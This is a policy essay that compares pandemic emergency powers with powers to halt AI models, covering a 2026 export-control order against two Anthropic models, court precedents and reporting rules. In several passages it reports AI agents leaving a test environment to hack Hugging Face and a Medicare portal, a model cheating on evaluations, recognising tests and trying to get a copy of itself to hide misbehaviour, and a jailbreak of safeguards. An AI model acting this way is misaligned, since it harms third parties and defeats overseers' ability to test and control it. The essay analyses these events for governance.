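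The European Commission can act on an evaluation without waiting for victims, so its power is the closest any of these jurisdictions comes to a trigger written for the test-result case. But its strongest measures concern models on the European market, and a developer that kept its model for internal use or released it only in the United States might escape them. The accompanying code of practice requires companies that follow it to report serious incidents quickly, and within two days when critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption, according to Zhang and colleagues. That would help in the hospital case if the developer knew its model was responsible.

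### The World Health Organization has no counterpart for AI

Governments had also agreed before 2020 on who could declare an international health emergency. The International Health Regulations give the decision to WHO's Director-General, who first seeks the advice of an emergency committee. The event must be extraordinary, pose a health risk to other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated response. A government that identifies such an event on its territory must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing it.

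Member states amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes came into force for most countries in September 2025. The Director-General can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a level above the existing one. It applies to a communicable disease that is, or is at high risk of, spreading widely across several countries, overwhelming health systems, and causing social and economic disruption. In January 2020 the emergency committee had wanted an intermediate alert below the existing level, but the amendments added this higher one. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026.

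No international body has a similar role for AI. If AI agents escaped from an American company and began running on servers in Brazil and Germany, no treaty like the health regulations would require the US government to tell the other governments within a day, and no official could declare an international emergency. In September 2024, an international group of experts, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, called on governments to create institutions for AI emergency preparedness.

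How much this weakens the comparison depends on what one expects such a body to do. WHO could not close a border or a factory in 2020, and a WHO for AI presumably could not switch off a model. It could still collect reports, announce that several governments were seeing the same event, and spare each of them from having to accuse a foreign company alone. That would help in the escaped-agents case. It would help less in the test-result case unless the rules went further than those for health, because WHO's regulations place duties on governments, and a government can report a test result only if the company has shared it.

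## The June 2026 order against two AI models, and how courts treat improvised powers

In June 2026 the US government stopped two frontier models under export control law, which lets the Commerce Department require American companies to get a licence before they send certain goods, software and technology abroad. President Trump declared no emergency, and the government used none of the emergency statutes. The restrictions lasted eighteen days and ended in an agreement between the government and Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, so no court decided whether they were lawful. The best guide to that question is how judges have treated officials who stretched other laws, first during the pandemic and then over tariffs.

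### From a voluntary framework to a worldwide shutdown

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the models with the strongest hacking abilities. Under it, developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump specified that nothing in this part of the order authorised mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

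A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that work on cyber defence. Officials had not yet built the voluntary framework, but according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (which tests frontier models for the British government) and others had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before the release. Anthropic also says that the government explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

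On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, called the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to warn him that Amazon's researchers had found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. Amazon competes with Anthropic, but it has also invested billions of dollars in the company and supplies much of its computing.

Accounts of the next day differ. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the models, and that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. A source familiar with Anthropic told the magazine that the company had no earlier sign that officials saw Fable 5 as a threat. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* cites a Politico report that senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade the company to take the model down voluntarily.

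At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get an individual licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees unless they were permanent US residents. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, but he threatened civil and criminal penalties and said it would last "until further notice", according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard.

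Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving Americans under Lutnick's order. But the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) noted that the UK AI Security Institute lost access to models it was still evaluating.

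The global effect therefore depended on how Anthropic signed up its customers. The company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). A developer that could sort its users by nationality could obey the same letter and keep its model available at home, so an official who thought the model too dangerous for anyone would need a different law.

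### The two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a White House adviser who had previously led its AI policy, published the fullest version of the government's case on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had got past the barrier between the consumer model and the hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to repair the barrier or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks thought this was inconsistent because Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He said the administration had acted reluctantly, wanted to lift the restriction after a repair, and was not pursuing an older quarrel. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a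 senior official told Politico the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

The news site Semafor, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos, and this suspicion may have been a further reason for the order. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised the suspected access in their conversations about Fable 5, and that the company blocks access from inside China.

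Anthropic did not deny that the safeguards could be bypassed, but it argued that the flaw was narrow, that the government had offered only verbal evidence of it, and that the software vulnerabilities it exposed were minor, already known, and within reach of other public models. It had said at launch that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to bypasses. It argued that if one narrow flaw justified a recall, almost no developer could release a new model. In a later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that every other model it tested, including several weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report.

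Many security professionals agreed with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restrictions. It had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding software flaws but "not uniquely good", and that Chinese models anyone can download were only months behind. They argued that taking the best tools away from defenders was therefore itself dangerous, and asked for an open and scientific process for assessing such risks in future. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen a copy of Amazon's findings, said the findings concerned defensive work and did not involve mass exploitation of the model.

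On the technical question, the public evidence favours Anthropic, but much of it comes from the company's own tests and from people who use such tools and want to keep them. The government never set out its evidence in comparable detail. Officials also had reason to worry regardless of how serious this flaw was. The underlying model was acceptable for public release only because of its safeguards, and an outside team had found a way past them within two days. Officials could reasonably fear that someone would find a worse flaw. But in June there was no agreed scale for judging whether that fear justified stopping the model for everyone.

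### How the restrictions ended

Technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department in Washington on 15 June. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests frontier models, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's testers were much less alarmed than the officials who sent the letter.

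Lutnick attached conditions. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed to watch for security problems and fix them, contribute to standards for later models, and tell officials about malicious use. In its own, longer list of commitments, Anthropic promised designated officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant flaws, and computing power for government research.

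In effect, Anthropic accepted a fuller version of the voluntary framework that Trump had announced on 2 June. None of the published conditions concerns keeping the model away from foreigners, the letter's only requirement. That mismatch would probably have come up in court.

### Whether using a model is an export

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department normally controls a product by listing it in public regulations. It can also send one company a private "is informed" letter, which tells the company that a particular transaction now needs a licence. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) says the department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The article found nothing new in the tool but called the breadth of this order unprecedented.

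The letter also relied on the deemed-export rule. When an American company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, this rule treats the release as an export to that person's home country. If an engineer from India reads secret chip designs in California, the law treats the designs as exported to India. The rule makes sense for designs because the engineer can take the knowledge home.

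It is much less clear that the rule covers somebody who types a question into Fable 5 and gets a reply. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things that the government might be controlling:

- The model's weights are the easiest to call technology. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, including some of the people it needs to repair the safeguards.
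- Some of the model's answers might count as technology, if they contain information that someone needs to develop a controlled product such as hacking software. That would support a control on those answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that the company's filters could not hold them back.
- Use of the running model is the broadest possibility and the most doubtful. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access. The House would hardly have needed the bill if the law already did this.

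Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay written after the text of the letter became public, is more sceptical. It notes that the department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. And the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

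The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If users can extract a model's abilities through its answers, access starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. According to the essay, the comparison with object code weakens this reply too, because the regulations do not treat the possibility of laborious extraction as a release.

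The regulation Lutnick cited covers military intelligence uses in a defined group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but he applied the restriction to people from every country. A ban on access from the listed countries would have been far easier to defend. Anthropic could also have easily complied with it without closing the models, since it says it already blocks China.

The instrument would work differently in the three invented cases. In the hospital case, a letter might cut off foreign attackers who were using the model through the developer's servers, but not attackers with their own copy. It would be almost useless against the escaped agents, because the company could not obey it. It would be most powerful in the test-result case, where a developer that could not check its customers' nationality might have to postpone the release. The June order resembled that case,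 because officials acted on a report and no one had shown that the flaw had caused any harm.

### What judges allowed in the pandemic

People who expect courts to defer in an emergency usually cite *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). The board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had ordered residents to get vaccinated against smallpox. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused, and the state fined him five dollars. The Supreme Court upheld the law 7–2. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that a community may protect itself against an epidemic, and that judges should intervene only if a measure has "no real or substantial relation" to public health or plainly invades a constitutional right.

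That is generous to officials, and a government lawyer defending an AI order would quote it. But the Massachusetts legislature had specifically allowed local boards to require vaccination, and the Cambridge board had found that smallpox was spreading. Jacobson argued that the Constitution forbade the board's action, and did not dispute that the law covered it. In the Anthropic case, the first dispute is whether any law authorised the order, and Harlan's opinion is little help with that.

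Two rulings from the COVID-19 pandemic are closer. In *Alabama Association of Realtors* (2021), landlords challenged a ban on evictions by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Congress had passed a temporary ban in 2020 and let it expire. The agency then imposed its own under a 1944 law that lets health officials make the rules they consider necessary to stop disease from spreading between states. It reasoned that people who lose their homes move in with others and carry the virus there.

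The Supreme Court sided with the landlords by six votes to three. The 1944 law lists measures such as inspection, fumigation and the destruction of infected animals, which act directly on the disease, whereas stopping evictions affected infection only through a long chain of events. The majority added that the ban covered at least 80 per cent of the country, and it applied the major questions doctrine, the courts' rule that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political weight. It held that a good purpose could not make up for the missing authority, though it did not deny that the virus was dangerous.

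*National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022) concerned a true emergency power. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration can issue a temporary rule without the usual consultation if workers face a "grave danger" from a new hazard. It used this power to make employers with 100 or more staff require either vaccination or masks and weekly tests. The rule covered about 84 million people. The Court blocked it, again by six to three, because Congress had given the agency power only over dangers at work, and people could also catch COVID-19 at home, at school or at a football match. The majority noted that the agency had not made a rule like it in its half-century of existence. It would have accepted narrower rules for places where the job itself raised the risk, such as laboratories that handle the virus.

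On the same day, the Court allowed a vaccine rule for staff at hospitals and clinics that take federal health insurance money. Five justices thought this rule resembled the infection controls that the health secretary already imposed on such places. Both vaccine rules responded to the same virus, and the outcome depended on whether each rule was the kind of measure its statute dealt with.

By that test, the Commerce Department would call the June letter ordinary export control, since it kept a dangerous technology from foreigners. A challenger would reply that officials were really regulating product safety. They had told Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it from everybody, and they relented when the company improved the safeguards and promised to cooperate. A court would probably not ignore this history entirely, but judges are often reluctant to second-guess officials who cite national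 security. In Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, which labelled the company a supply-chain risk, judges have disagreed about how far to trust such claims. A California judge found the label to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The next month a divided appeals panel in Washington accepted the Pentagon's security grounds, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

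### The tariff ruling of February 2026

Less than four months before Lutnick's letter, the Supreme Court had ruled on emergency powers again, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. Trump had cited drug trafficking and trade deficits as emergencies and used IEEPA to impose tariffs. The Act lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, and the Court decided six to three that this did not include tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the words "cannot bear such weight" and that no earlier president had read them that way, as SCOTUSblog (2026) reported.

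The six justices did not agree on the reason. In one part of his opinion, Roberts relied on the major questions doctrine and wrote that it has no exception for emergency statutes (quoted in Reason, 2026). Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part, so it had three votes and not a majority (The Regulatory Review, *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, 2026). Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. Someone challenging an AI order would do better to begin with the wording of the law, which all six were willing to enforce strictly.

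The ruling does not settle whether the June letter was lawful. IEEPA does not mention tariffs, but Lutnick used a different statute, which Congress wrote to control exports of sensitive technology. Lawfare noted that the government had also accepted that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. It would be unlikely to concede the same about keeping dangerous technology from foreign armies. But Lutnick, too, was giving old words a new and much wider meaning. A letter that covered only the weights, or only users in the listed countries, would have had a fair chance in court. The letter he sent looks weaker because it treated any foreigner's use of the model as an export and gave no reasons.

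### The Legion lawsuit and free speech

One customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, so the restriction applied directly to its staff. The company asked the court to cancel the order and said the harm to its business was "existential" because it could not regain ground lost to competitors. Anthropic took no part in the suit.

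Legion's complaint, quoted in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), argued that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine and argued that IEEPA could not authorize the order because it exempts informational materials. No judge ruled on any of these arguments. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims after the government lifted the controls. HSF Kramer concluded that other companies might also get faster results by negotiating than by suing.

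A limit on a model's outputs restricts what people can ask and read, whereas a quarantine restricts where people go because of what they may be carrying. The Harvard Law Review essay connects the exemption for informational materials, and the export regulations' exception for software that is already widely available, with the First Amendment's protection of free access to information.

The strength of the objection depends on the order. A ban on all use blocks translations and legal drafts along with hacking code, so a court could fairly ask why the government needed to block so much. A filter that blocks only functional attack code is easier to defend, because officials can say they are controlling a tool and not restricting ideas. An order to keep an unreleased model switched off would be harder to classify, since nobody outside the company has read anything it produced.

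### What a declaration would have added

When Azar declared the health emergency in January 2020, he published a one-sentence finding. The law required him to notify Congress within 48 hours, and the declaration would lapse after 90 days unless he renewed it. Lutnick's letter was private, gave no reasons and had no end date. A declaration tells the public that an official has made a judgement and gives Congress something to vote on. It does not guarantee careful reasoning, as Azar's finding shows, and the National Emergencies Act sets no factual test for declaring an emergency.

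The June letter shows that a government can stop a model within hours without any of this. Judges could in principle have provided the missing review, but the restrictions ended a week after Legion sued. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. If a company agrees to such a request, a court has no order to review.

In its statement announcing the shutdown, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process with clear rules and a basis in technical facts. Congress has not created such a process, so an official who receives another report like Amazon's could send the same kind of letter.

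## Counting cases and measuring danger from AI

Howard Lutnick ordered the June restrictions because of a report about a flaw, and had no figure for any harm the flaw had caused. Governors who closed businesses in the spring of 2020 could cite a case count that rose every day. Critics of the COVID-19 precedent say that an AI crisis would have no such number, or would have one only when it was too late to act. They are right about alarming test results, but only partly right about AI incidents that have already happened. The case count in early 2020 was also much less reliable than it looked.

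### What a case count is for

A confirmed case shows that the danger exists, and repeated counts show how fast it is growing. If cases double every 3 days, an official who sees 1,000 cases and waits two weeks for better evidence will then have about 25,000. This is a strong reason to act before the evidence is complete, but the official can only make this argument if they know the doubling time.

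Deaths are harder to miss than infections, but they come later. People who died of COVID-19 in 2020 typically died about three weeks after catching it. Infections that double every three days grow 128-fold in that time, so a first death meant the outbreak was already large.

Case counts also help officials judge whether an order works. If cases doubled every three days before a stay-at-home order and every ten days afterwards, the order may have helped, although people had often begun staying at home before they were told to. If officials order an AI model switched off and no attack follows, they cannot check in this way whether the order prevented one or nobody was planning one.

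### How visible the virus was

When Alex Azar declared the US public health emergency on 31 January 2020, the country had six or seven confirmed cases. The number was low partly because hardly anyone could get a test. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did the testing at its own laboratory, mostly for people who had recently been to China or had been close to a confirmed patient.

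In early February the CDC sent test kits to state laboratories. Many found that one component gave a positive signal on samples containing no virus, and most could not use the kits for weeks. On 26 February the agency told them to leave the faulty component out. That day it also confirmed a case in California with no known link to travel. The patient's doctors had asked for a test days earlier, but she had not met the CDC's criteria. Officials thought the virus had first killed an American at the end of February, until a Californian coroner found in April that a woman had died of it on 6 February.

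The 1,645 infections that Donald Trump cited on 13 March reflected both the spread of the virus and a belated increase in testing. Changing the definition of a case could also raise the count. The Chinese province of Hubei added nearly 15,000 cases in one day in February, mostly because it had begun counting patients whom doctors had diagnosed without a laboratory test.

Researchers later used antibodies, which remain in the blood after an infection, to estimate how many cases officials had missed. A CDC team led by Fiona Havers tested leftover blood samples taken in ten parts of the United States between late March and mid-May 2020. The team estimated 6 to 24 times as many infections as reported cases, depending on the place.

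Antibody tests made mistakes too. In April a Stanford team tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, and got 50 positive results. It estimated that the county had 50 to 85 times as many infections as confirmed cases. Critics replied that a test that was wrong about 1.5 per cent of uninfected people would produce 50 positives even if nobody in the sample had had the virus. The team had measured a lower error rate, but on too few samples to be sure of it. When a test looks for something rare, even a low error rate can make most of its positives false. Tests for dangerous AI models would have the same problem, because such models are presumably rare.

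Officials therefore had a usable count of cases by mid-March, but almost none in January. The March count was probably too low by a factor of about ten, but officials could still use it to follow the trend. If laboratories detect one in ten infections every week, the doubling time is right even though the total is far too low. Officials could track an AI crisis in a similar way if they had a method that found a steady share of incidents.

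### The attack on Hugging Face

Officials could measure three things about AI. The first is harm done, such as closed hospitals, stolen money or deaths. The second is incidents without serious harm, such as an AI agent entering a system without permission. The third is capability, meaning what a model can do in a test. During 2026, most of the evidence came from incidents, and people usually learned about them late.

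Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, was hacked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI (2026) later explained that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had been taking an internal test of hacking ability. The models reached the internet from the test environment and took test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. None of this was part of the test. OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model.

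Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. On 16 July it disclosed the break-in as the work of autonomous AI agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face whether it had been affected. OpenAI did not start investigating its own systems until 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face already had, and realised that both companies were looking at the same incident. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware article citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that the models seem to have been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them.

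For four days, the public knew about an attack by AI agents, but nobody had connected it to a developer. An official with the power to switch off a dangerous model would not have known which one to choose. In January 2020, a laboratory with a working test could at least tell whether a patient had the virus, but the evidence linking this attack to its source was in the developer's own records. The most useful power that week would have been the power to make every large developer search its records and report what it found within a day.

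The first estimate of the attack's size, one or two agents, was also far too low. A review by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that roughly 700 were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The first estimate was off by much more than the CDC's undercount of infections, but the number of agents is a poor guide to the damage, since one agent could have taken the same files.

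The figure of 700 came out on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR wrote the review with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The count would therefore exclude anything the agents did outside that week.

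### The Medicare portal

A quieter incident in June took far longer to come to light. An internal OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines when it got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. Australia's defence minister said the portal held combined figures on health care use, with no individual medical histories or bank details (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). OpenAI has found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

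The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the access to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days later. (It was already early on 19 June in Australia, so by Australian clocks the delay was 83 days.) Emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November make it possible to divide up those 83 days, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence:

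- OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It came up in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, which the company had begun after the Hugging Face attack.
- OpenAI then took another 29 days to send an email, which went to an address where members of the public report security flaws.
- Services Australia first looked at the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

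The 54 days before discovery were about as long as the time between the first confirmed US case of COVID-19 and Trump's declaration of a national emergency. Albanese acknowledged that the Australian government's systems had also failed to detect the access. If the Hugging Face attack had not prompted a search, quite possibly nobody would know about the portal today.

The first description was also incomplete. In the email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the longer account OpenAI released with its apology, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to extracts in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). An official deciding on an emergency order in the first few days would have been relying on the email.

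OpenAI's review identified activity on three other Australian sites, and it is not obvious how many should count as incidents. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get around access controls, and what they downloaded seems to have been public. At a health agency in Victoria, they used an exposed key, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the information should have been accessible. At a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, a model used a public tool that returned technical records as well as statistics. The total might be one if only successful break-ins count, but it would be four if every attempt or unintended access counts. Epidemiologists deal with this problem by agreeing on a case definition and keeping to it, but there is not yet a common definition for AI incidents.

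The sudden cluster of disclosures in the second half of 2026 is also hard to interpret. Anthropic, Google and Meta also reported incidents involving their agents. Agents may be breaking into more systems, or companies may simply be searching more thoroughly, as American laboratories did once they had tests that worked. Officials would need to know how many runs each company had searched, and over what period, to distinguish between these explanations.

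Past AI incidents can be easier to find than past infections because developers can keep records of what their agents do. OpenAI searched the records of its earlier runs and found an event that nobody had noticed. Doctors could not do that for most of the people who caught COVID-19 in February 2020. But an emergency official can use these records only if the company keeps them, searches them and hands over the results.

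### What capability tests can measure

Officials can't use incident counts to measure danger before the first incident. For an unreleased model, they have to rely on capability evaluations, which have become harder to interpret as models have improved.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In some cases it exploited faults in the test environment to learn about hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

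The result depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when someone is barefoot and over 3,000 pounds when the same person wears boots.

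METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That judgement seems reasonable, but it would be an awkward basis for an emergency order because a developer's lawyer would ask which of the three numbers the official had used, and why.

A time horizon also measures danger only indirectly. A model that can do a week of ordinary programming may or may not be able to shut down a hospital. Nor does a test of ability show whether the model will do something harmful without being asked.

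Danger is also harder to measure when models can recognise tests. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that this behaviour was so easy to spot, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR would worry more if later models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to hide it.

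A good result is harder to trust in AI testing than in a pandemic. In 2020, a fall in cases was good news unless laboratories were testing fewer people, which officials could check from the number of tests. If a new AI model misbehaves half as often as the last one, it may be better behaved or better at recognising evaluations. METR thinks that testing a model shortly before release cannot show which, and that outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Two years earlier, Wasil and colleagues included the same problem in a fictional loss-of-control scenario, in which the model can tell when it is being tested and the company's scientists fear that this will spoil their later evaluations.

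### Thresholds as a substitute for a count

Because AI danger has no case count, developers have tried deciding in advance which test results would require action. A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. For example, if a model can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, the company must protect the model's weights better or restrict access. Zhang and colleagues call a document that sets out such commitments a frontier safety policy, and report that twelve companies had published one by December 2025.

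Thresholds are attractive because people can agree on one without agreeing on how close the danger is. Someone who thinks AI will never help anybody make a weapon loses nothing by promising to act if it does. A threshold also makes it harder for a company to explain away a bad result, because the company set it before knowing whether its model would cross it.

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework that sorts risks into three tiers. A model that approaches a "yellow line" gets more protection and oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" may face limits on release or further development. The EU's code of practice asks companies to define at least one tier of capability that no current model has reached, and to estimate when they will reach it. Authorities could use these estimates to prepare, much as hospitals in 2020 used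 admission forecasts to plan bed capacity.

Zhang and colleagues want China to adopt thresholds of this kind, and compare testing models at regular intervals to monitoring earthquakes. Tests give less direct evidence of danger, because seismic instruments detect an earthquake that has begun, while an evaluation detects only an ability that somebody might use. The fire-resistant building code, which they also mention, is a closer parallel. An inspector can condemn a building before it catches fire, but has to rely on a standard that connects the materials to the risk of fire. The connection between an AI model's abilities and the risk of harm is still largely a matter of judgement.

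Tests don't always show clearly whether a model has reached a danger threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stronger protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold requiring them. Officials who used such thresholds to trigger emergency powers would have to decide what to do when the results were unclear. If they required proof of danger before acting, they would miss some dangerous models, but many harmless ones would be delayed if developers had to prove safety first.

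California has moved towards the first kind of rule. In November 2026, its officials proposed a power to halt a model only if they had "compelling evidence" that a catastrophe was close or that people might well lose control of the system, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They could use this power before anyone had been harmed. But developers cannot tell from the phrase "compelling evidence" which test result would be enough, and a published threshold could specify that.

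Zhang and colleagues accept that thresholds cover only dangers people have anticipated and can test for. Thresholds also depend on companies keeping their commitments. Eight of the twenty companies that promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks have not done so. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, which was the part of its policy most like an emergency brake. A government that used a company's own thresholds as its trigger would have to stop the company from changing them when a model came close to reaching them.

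### Reporting deadlines

Thresholds deal with capability. For incidents, lawmakers have mostly relied on deadlines for telling the government. These differ a good deal:

| Rule | What the developer must report | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery |
| California's SB 53 | An incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
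| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

The most important difference is in what counts as an incident. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that SB 53 covers incidents involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has come about. A catastrophic risk means 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in theft or damage. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly fall below that threshold. National Law Review's law firm summary, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), also lists incidents in which a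 model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, even if no one is injured. Some of the 2026 incidents might fit that category, but a developer could easily argue that they do not.

Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies in September to consider having the reporting rules cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The November recommendations would widen the rules and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The legislature has not yet acted on them.

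The Medicare incident roughly shows how much a deadline might help. OpenAI knew by 12 August. If a law had covered the incident and required the company to tell Australia within 15 days, the notice would have come 14 days earlier, on 27 August. A 72-hour limit would have brought it forward by 26 days, and a 48-hour limit by 27. New York's 72-hour deadline would thus have brought the notice 12 days sooner than California's current 15-day one, but neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed anything. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI published its first statement the day after it made the connection, soon enough to meet every limit in the table except possibly the 24-hour one.

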